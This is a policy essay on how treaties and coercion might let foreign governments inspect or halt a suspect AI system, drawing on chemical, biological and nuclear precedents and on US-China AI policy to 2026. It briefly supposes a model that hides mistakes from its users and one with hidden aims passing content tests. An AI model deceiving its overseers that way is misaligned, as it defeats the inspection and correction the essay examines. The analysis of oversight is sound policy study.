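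Managed access would have to work differently for AI, because inspectors can learn a good deal about a chemical plant with its computers off but can't examine a model that way. They could still count hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They think this could begin immediately if governments allowed the visits. These inspections would show how much computing power a host had, but not what its model was trying to do.

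The convention therefore lets a government hide things from inspectors but not refuse an inspection. In the 1998 law that put the convention into effect, Congress nevertheless allowed the president to deny an inspection of any American facility after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests (22 U.S.C. § 6727). In *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a briefing for Congress, Bowman (2002) notes that the treaty has no provision for such a denial and cites critics who said that using the power could put the United States in breach. The statute would protect the president in an American court, but a state cannot use its own laws to excuse a breach of a treaty.

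The power belongs to the president, not to the company that owns the site. The same law forbids anyone to obstruct an authorised inspection, so a firm that wanted to keep inspectors out would have to persuade the president to use the power. If the firm merely withheld consent, the government would need a criminal search warrant. A judge would decide whether there was probable cause, partly on evidence from the foreign state that had asked for the inspection. The warrant requirement is easier to reconcile with the convention than the president's power is, because the annex allows for a host state's constitutional limits on searches.

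No president has used the power to deny a challenge inspection, because no member has requested one anywhere since 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The American statute is unlikely to be the reason. Tucker's 2001 assessment, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that the US government publicly accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons but never asked for an inspection there. Tucker suggests that the US government may have been unwilling to reveal its intelligence, or may have feared that Iran would demand an inspection in return. Governments with leaked records of a foreign AI system would have the same two worries.

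### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add the inspections that the convention had lacked at the time of Sverdlovsk. By July 2001 they had a 218-page draft. More than 50 of about 55 negotiating states backed it as the basis for a decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the meeting in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes.

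Mahley's speech, reproduced in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), raised a security objection to the protocol and a technical one. The United States had described the most extensive biodefence programme of any participant, so it had the most secrets to lose. If the protocol required states to declare all such work, the risk to those secrets would be "truly unbearable". If it required less, a country with an illegal programme could hide it among sites exempt from declaration.

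The technical reason was that the chemical treaty's model did not fit biology. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable industrial plants, so an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work, and Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant sites. American officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information.

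That second argument doesn't depend on secrecy and would be a good reason for any state to doubt the draft, but it persuaded few others at the time. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, quote an official close to the talks who said the United States was the only country not to support the protocol. The delegates could not agree on a final report because they disagreed over whether to blame Washington. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". Secretary of State Colin Powell had denied that the Clinton administration would have embraced the protocol, but Elisa Harris, a former Clinton official, wrote that it would have.

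AI resembles both industries in some ways. Training a frontier model has usually required thousands of specialised chips in large, recognisable buildings, which is closer to chemistry. But Scher and Thiergart warn that developers trying to evade an agreement could spread training over many smaller data centres, and that inspectors might then have to monitor quite small ones. Running a copy of a finished model also takes less hardware than training it. Mahley's argument fits AI better as more of this work moves to ordinary sites.

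### Trade law and the right to judge one's own security

All these clauses raise the question of who decides whether a security claim is genuine, which trade law has answered most fully. Governments that cannot inspect a foreign AI system may try to ban it or tax the host's exports, and the host may retaliate. Either side could then rely on Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on trade in goods that the World Trade Organization (WTO) now administers. The WTO's agreement on services, which might cover access to a model over the internet, has a very similar clause.

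Article XXI lets a state withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. It also lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, provided that the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or is taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. For decades the United States and some other governments held that the words "which it considers" left the whole matter to the state concerned.

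In *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, decided in April 2019, a WTO panel rejected Russia's argument that the panel had no power to examine its claim of an emergency. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail on their way to Kazakhstan and other countries. The panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed, which it took to mean something like armed conflict, a serious crisis or heightened tension. It let Russia largely define its own essential security interests, but required Russia to act in good faith and its measures to bear at least a plausible relation to those interests.

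Russia won under this test because its relations with Ukraine had plainly broken down in 2014. A government that used security as a cover for ordinary protectionism would fail the test, but one defending an AI system that its armed forces used every day during a crisis with a rival would probably pass. The panel ruled only on the right to take action, not on the separate right to withhold information, which is not limited to a list of circumstances.

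Enforcement is also weak. In December 2022 other WTO panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to review such decisions, and appealed. The Appellate Body had lacked enough judges to hear appeals since 2019, partly because the United States had blocked appointments, so the rulings never took effect. A WTO panel cannot send experts into a data centre or order a company to switch off a model, and a state that wins its case gets at most permission to retaliate in trade.

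### A commercial model in a defence ministry

Suppose a German company sells access to a frontier model across Europe. The German defence ministry runs a copy, adapted for planning military operations, on its own computers. The company's engineers then find signs that the model hides mistakes from its users, and the fault is probably in both copies. Three texts from 2024 might apply.

The European Union's AI Act is the only one that gives an outside authority real powers. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, and leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched. The commercial service is not exclusively military, so the Act covers it. The European Commission can demand documents and test the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require the company to reduce a serious risk, or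 to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act as adopted allowed it to enforce these demands from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act does not cover the ministry's copy. According to the Act's preamble, a civilian system falls outside the rules when it is used for defence, and covering a product with both uses does not stop defence bodies from using it. The Commission could therefore find the fault in the commercial version and take that version off the market while the ministry went on using the same model.

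The word "exclusively" still prevents a company from escaping the Act by signing one defence contract, because the company would also have to give up its civilian customers in Europe. If the company and the ministry were American, the Commission could examine the model as long as the company sold it in Europe. The company could end this scrutiny by leaving the European market, and the Commission has no power to halt computers in Virginia or Texas.

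The second text is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the day it opened in September 2024. Article 3 places "matters relating to national defence" entirely outside the convention. A state also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The ministry's planning system therefore falls outside the convention. Each government chooses how to deal with risks from private companies, including those from the commercial version. A conference of the parties receives reports and can make recommendations, but it cannot demand to see the model. Each government must consider for itself whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium.

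The third is the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States drafted and the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. It covers only AI systems "in the non-military domain". The resolution encourages governments to test systems before and after release and to develop safeguards, and these recommendations would cover the company's service. They are not binding, and the resolution created no body to monitor compliance. A foreign government could cite the resolution in a letter to Berlin, but only about the commercial copy. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views.

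An outside body could therefore demand access to the commercial copy and have the model taken off the European market. None of the three gives an outside body the right to access the ministry's copy or halt it. Germany could refuse without invoking an emergency, giving notice or explaining itself, all of which it would have to do to leave the NPT.

### Whether the exceptions are worth their price

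The best argument for national-security exceptions is that the major powers would not have joined the treaties without them. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, only seven more than the two-thirds it needed, and Tucker reports that the Clinton administration accepted the exemptions as part of a deal with Senate leaders to secure ratification. The United States, which had the second-largest declared stockpile, then joined the treaty, and routine inspections of American sites went ahead. The EU had less choice about including an exception, because its founding treaties leave national security to the member states.

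It is difficult to tell how large an exception a treaty needs. Amy Smithson wrote *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* for *Issues in Science and Technology* early in 1998, while the American statute was still before Congress. She pointed out that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the treaty's inspections as they stood. The senators were asking for more protection than the organizations that held the secrets. Concessions also don't always secure membership. The United States rejected the biological protocol even though it included several elements the country had demanded.

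Smithson also predicted that other countries would copy the American loophole and use it against American requests. This was partly right. By 2001, according to Tucker, India and Russia had taken steps to duplicate the exemptions. European governments also responded to American non-compliance with their own. The United States declared its chemical plants three years late, which left European companies with most of the routine inspections, and in 1999 European governments refused to accept more until Washington complied.

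For AI, the more serious objection is that the exceptions hide the systems with the most dangerous connections, those to weapons and intelligence networks. Defence ministries might guard their systems better than companies do, by keeping them on networks with no link to the internet, but outsiders cannot find out whether a particular ministry does.

Managed access in the chemical treaty is a better compromise than a blanket exclusion. The host may cover whatever it chooses, but it must still address the suspicion, and refusing all access would break the treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an AI agreement could also define a refusal to cooperate as a violation, or let other states presume that the host was hiding a violation. Rivals might not accept such a rule, and the chemical treaty offers little evidence of how it would work,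 because in nearly three decades no government has been willing to request the kind of inspection that would test it.

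## What outside pressure did to nuclear programmes, 1981 to 2026

Governments that wanted to stop a foreign nuclear programme have bombed reactors, cut off trade, offered fuel and money, and gone to war. The results have varied widely. Taiwan closed a reactor when the United States told it to, while North Korea left the NPT and tested a bomb. A host state that refused to stop a suspect AI system might face similar pressure, and these cases give some idea of which governments yield to it.

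### Iraq

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources to reassess the attack and concluded that it triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Losing the reactor also forced Iraqi scientists onto a slower route, enriching uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

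Scholars disagree about how much the strike delayed Iraq's programme. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that the delay was long, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, argues that Israel's strikes on Iraq and later on Syria set both programmes back far longer than technical problems would have. Syria's case supports this view better than Iraq's. Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007, although the civil war that began in 2011 might have ended the project anyway.

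Both sides could be partly right about Iraq, because an attack can slow a programme while making the country's leaders want it more. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that such attacks are relatively rare, so there are few cases to learn from.

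Iraq lost its nuclear programme after it invaded Kuwait in 1990 and an American-led coalition drove it out. As a condition of the ceasefire, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and let inspectors confirm that it had, and kept sanctions in place meanwhile. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing lorries carrying enrichment equipment. In September officials held another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not hand back documents about the weapons programme. The inspectors kept the documents, and over the next few years the IAEA removed or destroyed the rest of the programme. Few states have had to accept such intrusive inspections, and Iraq accepted them only after losing a war.

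Iraq then failed to convince others that it had disarmed. In the summer of 1991 it had secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons without inspectors present and with few records. It later said the weapons were gone but could not prove it, and it had lied too often to be believed. Inspectors left in 1998 and returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

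The same investigators found that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to keep believing that Iraq might have forbidden weapons. A state that switched off its best AI system could face the same problem. It would want the governments that had demanded the shutdown to know, but it might not want its rival to know. A government also has less reason to comply if it expects its accusers not to believe it.

### North Korea

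North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors verify its nuclear material until 1992. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch. The inspectors' samples pointed to several batches, and American satellite photographs showed two places at the Yongbyon nuclear centre where North Korea appeared to have hidden waste. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection, a rarely used procedure for visiting places that a state has not declared. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and in March it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

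The crisis returned in 1994, when North Korea unloaded reactor fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs. The Clinton administration prepared sanctions and studied an air strike on Yongbyon. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war, and its artillery could reach Seoul. In June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang to negotiate, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium plant, and inspectors monitored the freeze. In return it was to get 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs.

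The two sides agreed to postpone the special inspection until much of the first power reactor was complete, and it never took place. North Korea had agreed to stop its plant but still refused to reveal what it had done there. If a state hosting an AI system offered the same bargain, foreign governments that mainly feared future harm might be wise to accept it.

The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years. By 2002 the promised reactors were years behind schedule, and American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions with China's support, but North Korea had tested five more bombs by 2017. It traded little with anyone except China,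 which did not want the regime to collapse.

### Iran before the strikes

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed two secret nuclear sites, one of them an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran said it wanted fuel for power stations, which generally use uranium enriched to no more than 5 per cent. Bombs need about 90 per cent, but the same machines, called centrifuges, can produce both.

Pressure on Iran worked at first. In October 2003, with American troops in neighbouring Iraq, Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had also halted secret weapons work in autumn 2003, mainly because of international pressure. After the 2003 promise, the three European countries asked Iran to give up enrichment permanently, but Iran refused and resumed its nuclear work in stages from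 August 2005.

Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, most of which imposed or tightened sanctions. Iran had one chain of 164 centrifuges running in April 2006 and about 19,000 centrifuges installed by the end of 2013.

Iran's parliament also tried to protect the programme by law. On 23 June 2015, three weeks before the end of negotiations with six world powers, it voted 213 to 10, with 6 abstentions, to require the government to protect the nation's nuclear "rights and achievements". The act limited the IAEA to conventional inspections and barred it from military bases, other sensitive sites, documents and scientists. It also required all sanctions to be lifted on the day Iran began to carry out its side of any deal.

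The June law did not prevent a compromise. The agreement of 14 July 2015 let the IAEA request access to undeclared sites, including military ones, and set up a procedure to settle disputes within 24 days. In October Iran's parliament replaced the June law with one allowing the government to carry out the agreement, although inspectors still needed approval from the Supreme National Security Council to enter military sites. Some Iranian officials had described the June law as support for their negotiators. If a legislature passed a law against foreign inspection of the country's AI systems, that might also be a bargaining position.

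Sanctions were hurting Iran much more by then, because the European Union had stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012 and American law penalised banks that handled other countries' purchases. But the United States had also dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. Iran gave up about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and removed two-thirds of its centrifuges. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the sanctions and how much to the smaller demand.

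Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with the agreement, but President Trump withdrew from it in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits a year later. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. That would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to an IAEA measure cited in Kiprinform's *IAEA urges Iran to allow inspections of all nuclear sites*.

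### Iran after the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that Iran's president signed a law in July suspending cooperation with the agency, which replied that the inspection agreement could not be suspended under any circumstances.

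Iran then made some concessions. In September 2025 its foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. By November, according to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had visited many of the sites that the attacks had not damaged. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for an account of Iran's uranium, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran had already called the agreement void and had taken no steps to implement it, so the resolution may not have been the main reason Iran ended it.

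In February 2026 Iran wrote to the IAEA that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". The phrase closely resembles the security exception in trade law, but the IAEA recognises no such exception to Iran's inspection agreement. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and a much larger war began. Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

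The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026 to end the fighting. American officials said it required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). On 22 June the United States announced that Iran had agreed to invite inspectors back. The next day Iran said it would not let them visit the bombed sites, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The truce collapsed in July.

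By late November inspectors still had not entered the sites bombed in 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reported that their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power station, which the strikes had not damaged. Iran argued that the United States, as a member of the IAEA's board, would learn whatever inspectors found and could use it for further attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany called this stonewalling.

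Iran's argument is partly sound, because an inspector who confirmed where the surviving uranium was would also confirm a target. It is weaker for the main enrichment plants, which were public knowledge and which Israel and the United States could find without inspectors. An attack can also cut off access that inspectors were about to get. According to *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Iran told the agency in June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked. In September 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, as the four Western governments complained in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK Government, 2026).

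The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and Iranian officials said that the country had stopped enriching, which sanctions had not achieved. President Trump said in November 2026 that he would bomb Iran again because it was "the only answer" in the long term. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) argues that neither bombing nor sanctions can destroy Iran's ability to make a weapon or force it to give up what it considers its rights. The association campaigns for negotiated arms control, but the IAEA's reports support part of its case, because the agency cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran now has or where it is.

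Diplomacy was going no better in early December. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Iran's security chief had ruled out sending the uranium abroad. CBS News reported in *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* that the United States was blockading Iranian ports and that Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes.

Some writers have proposed that states sabotage rivals' dangerous AI projects. The Iranian case suggests that the first attack could end any chance of inspection, because the host would suspect every later inspector of gathering information for the next attack. Bombs would also do less lasting damage to an AI programme than to Iran's centrifuges, which had taken years to build, because a copy of the model could run at another data centre.

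### Governments that gave up their programmes

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. After the United States and other governments protested, South Africa abandoned the test site but went on to build six bombs. It built them under an arms embargo and growing trade sanctions, though these were aimed mainly at apartheid.

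F. W. de Klerk, who became South Africa's president in 1989, ordered the country's bombs dismantled. Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the bombs had lost much of their purpose, and keeping them would have made it harder to end the country's isolation. Some historians add that the white government did not want a future black government to inherit them. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, but de Klerk disclosed the weapons only in March 1993. His officials destroyed most of the weapons documents, but the enrichment plant's operating records survived, whereas Iraq had no comparable records to support its own denials. South Africa also invited inspectors to go wherever they liked, and they found no sign that any bomb material was missing.

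That last motive may be the most relevant to AI. A government might give up a powerful system because it feared who, or what, would end up controlling it. Misalignment is a reason of this kind, and it would not depend on foreign pressure.

Libya gave up much less. It had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network but was still far from making a weapon. Secret talks with Britain and the United States began in March 2003, around the time of the invasion of Iraq. In October, Britain, the United States and their partners intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December Muammar Gaddafi renounced the programme. American aircraft soon flew the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee.

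The Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision to give up its nuclear programme. In *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), the political scientists Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock gave more weight to years of sanctions and diplomacy. They stressed that the United States and Britain had asked Gaddafi to change his policies without insisting on his removal from power. Gaddafi had wanted for years to end the sanctions imposed after Libyan agents bombed an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988.

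In 2011 an uprising began in Libya, NATO aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had said in March that Libya's disarmament deal was a trick to make the country easier to invade. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and handing it to the West. Nobody knows whether Libya could have finished a bomb by 2011, or whether a bomb would have saved Gaddafi from a revolt at home. Even so, when American national security adviser John Bolton suggested the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, its officials reacted so angrily that a planned summit nearly collapsed.

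Taiwan's case is closer to a direct demand for a shutdown. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear engineer who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States with evidence of weapons work. The US government demanded that Taiwan close its largest research reactor, and Taiwan did so that year. Taiwan faced a real threat from China, so it had at least as much reason as Iran to want a bomb. But it relied on American arms to defend itself and could not risk losing them.

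### Programmes that sanctions may have prevented

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, examines two cases in detail, Taiwan and South Korea. South Korea dropped a plan to buy a French plutonium plant in 1976 after the United States threatened their alliance. Miller combined these histories with a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and a new data set of American sanctions against nuclear programmes.

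Miller found that since the late 1970s, when American law made the threat of sanctions credible, that threat had deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes, but sanctions had failed to halt programmes already under way. A government that depends heavily on American trade or protection expects sanctions to hurt, so it never starts a programme. The governments that start anyway expect to withstand sanctions, and they usually do. Looking only at the countries that the United States sanctioned therefore makes sanctions seem less effective than they are.

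This selection problem makes the theory difficult to test. A government that considers a bomb and decides against it may leave no record, so outsiders may be unable to tell it from one that never wanted a bomb. American allies had another reason to abstain, since the United States promised to defend them. Miller's statistics can show that dependent countries started fewer programmes, but they cannot fully separate the effect of fear of sanctions from that of confidence in American protection.

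Etel Solingen, another political scientist, put more emphasis on domestic politics. *Nuclear Logics* (2007) compares how leaders kept power in nine states in East Asia and the Middle East. Leaders who relied on exports and foreign investment tended to avoid nuclear weapons, because a weapons programme would frighten off customers and lenders. Leaders who built their rule on self-sufficiency had less to lose, and some gained from confrontation. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and North Korea fit this pattern well. Israel fits less well, since it relied on foreign support and still built the bomb.

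The countries that lead in AI already have frontier systems, so it is too late to deter their programmes before they start. Deterrence might still work on the next model. No customers or military users depend on a model before its training run begins, so a government could agree to limit it more easily than it could agree to switch off a system already in use.

### What the United States or China would have in common with them

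Neither country depends on a protector as Taiwan did. Both have nuclear weapons, which makes an attack on their data centres far more dangerous than the attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran, and both can veto Security Council sanctions. Their leaders have also seen the United States abandon an agreement that Iran was keeping, so a promise of rewards for restraint might not persuade them.

Trade gives outsiders some leverage. American AI companies rely on chips from Taiwan, and China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China sells a lot to the countries that might pressure it, and its chipmakers want foreign machines. By Solingen's reasoning, leaders who need that trade should be reluctant to risk a confrontation. But sanctions on either country would badly hurt the countries that imposed them, and Taiwan could hardly cut off chips to the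 United States, which supplies it with arms.

The danger behind South Africa's nuclear programme had faded by 1989, but the danger behind each country's AI programme has not. Each country mainly fears the other's AI, and that fear would remain if only third countries asked it to stop. The request would be easier to accept if the rival offered to suspend a comparable system at the same time, although each side would need a way to check that the other had done so.

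The United States and China could yield more safely in one respect than Gaddafi or Kim Jong Il, North Korea's leader in 2003. Both leaders could think their survival depended on a nuclear weapon. If the United States or China suspended one AI model, it would still have its nuclear forces and its other AI systems, so it would give up an advantage but keep its basic defence. The request could also be small. Iran refused to end enrichment permanently but twice accepted limits on it. A government might likewise reject a ban on its most advanced AI but agree to isolate one model for three months while engineers looked for a fault.

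Smaller countries that host data centres for American companies are in a position more like Taiwan's. They rely on the United States for chips and often for defence, so they would probably shut a system down if Washington asked. If Washington wanted the system to keep running, they would find it hard to shut it down at anyone else's request.

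## How Washington and Beijing made AI a security matter, 2017 to 2025

A foreign request to stop an American or Chinese AI system would reach a government that has spent years calling AI essential to national power. In 2017 AI was still mostly a commercial technology in both countries. To treat it as a security matter, Chinese leaders had to persuade local governments and companies to put money and effort into it, while American officials had to persuade Congress and the White House to spend public money and cut off exports to China.

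### China's 2017 plan

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council called AI "a strategic technology that will lead in the future" and warned that other major countries were already using it to strengthen their economies and security. It presented China's place among the great powers as at stake, and admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

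The State Council planned for the core AI industry to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 1 trillion in 2030, and it told civilian and military researchers to share their results. But much of the plan was ordinary industrial policy. Companies were to choose their own technical routes, researchers were to share code openly, and AI was to improve hospitals, pensions and courts. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

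Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that the central government used the language of security to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. A one-party state can fund an industry without asking anyone, so it needed these groups' effort more than their permission. Old anxieties about technological weakness, the Party's concern for its own survival and tension with the United States made the message easier to accept.

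Zeng concluded that describing AI as a security matter helped to convince people inside China but could damage the industry it was meant to promote. An inward-looking, nationalistic policy might seriously harm Chinese AI companies and undermine the country's hopes of leading the field.

Local governments took up the call to build, but *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) describes how they often put economic growth ahead of the central government's security and defence aims. China had planned to make 70 per cent of the chips it needed by 2025, but estimates for 2024 put the figure at about 30 per cent. Beijing has coordinated the work more tightly since 2022, and in July 2025 China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly criticized local governments for reckless investment in strategic industries.

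### The American commission and the chip controls

In 2018 the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. In the commission's March 2021 report, the chair and vice-chair wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They feared that China would overtake the United States in a technology that could decide future wars.

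NSCAI's *Final Report* called for leadership from the White House, action by cabinet members and support from both parties in Congress. It recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, partly by using "choke points" in the supply chain to slow China down. It also recommended that Washington declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons and seek the same promise from Beijing and Moscow. Congress accepted the case for spending and, in July 2022, passed the CHIPS and Science Act with votes from both parties, providing about $52 billion for the chip industry.

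On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Officials stressed military uses in the announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The rule itself also cited weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

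Exporters needed a licence for any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, if its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, just met both conditions. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers chips with slower connections, the A800 and H800, until the department dropped the connection test in October 2023.

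Officials had also changed their aim. The United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), officials said the new approach was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", a phrase that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had used in September.

This step required persuading far fewer people than the subsidies had. Congress had given the executive broad power over exports in 2018, so the department could issue the rule first and invite comments afterwards. Washington did have to persuade the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the equipment, and both restricted their own exports in 2023. Max is unsure whether European companies would accept similar American warnings about buying Chinese AI hardware, since many have had good experience with it.

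China complained to the WTO about the controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that national security was not a fit subject for WTO disputes. The controls did not shield any American system, but they made it harder for Washington to ask for access to a Chinese one. American officials asking to inspect a Chinese data centre would represent the government that was trying to keep chips out of it, and China could suspect, much as Iran did, that inspectors were collecting information for the next round of restrictions.

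### Beijing's two responses in 2023

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the chip controls. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that ChatGPT's success made Chinese leaders worry that China was losing the competition and that chatbots might undermine the Party's ideology and its hold on power. The second worry led them to regulate Chinese developers.

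The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, issued a strict first draft of its AI rules in April 2023. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), the final rules that July dropped a general licensing requirement and a demand for accuracy that no company could have met, but kept security assessments and the duties to file details of algorithms with the state and uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard issued in February 2024 requires companies to test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Models must also decline at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions they are supposed to refuse. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 AI services.

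China could therefore take a misbehaving chatbot offline without foreign prompting. But the tests mainly check for forbidden content, and a model with hidden aims of its own could pass them. The rules also apply only to services offered to the public in China, so a company does not have to file a model it develops for its own use or for the armed forces.

Beijing directed its other response at developing countries, this time presenting exclusion from AI as the threat. In July 2023 its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. In October Xi announced an initiative on AI governance at a forum for countries in China's Belt and Road investment programme, and China sent the text to the UN Secretary-General in a letter dated 23 October.

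The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) contains passages that would support a request to examine a suspect system and others that would help a host refuse. China said that AI should always remain under human control and that others should be able to review, monitor and trace it. It also backed UN talks about an international institution to govern AI. But China asserted an equal right of all countries to develop AI, opposed "unilateral coercive measures", and wanted decisions by consensus. If one member's objection can block a decision, a UN institution could not order a shutdown that the host opposed. Gromyko wanted to keep the same power to block decisions when he defended the Security Council veto in 1946.

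### American oversight in the name of security

Washington also began to use security law on its own developers. On 30 October 2023 President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than any model then in use had required, had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model's files, and the results of its safety tests. Biden presented both the country's safety and its lead as at stake. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so the government needed security powers to require companies to share their test results.

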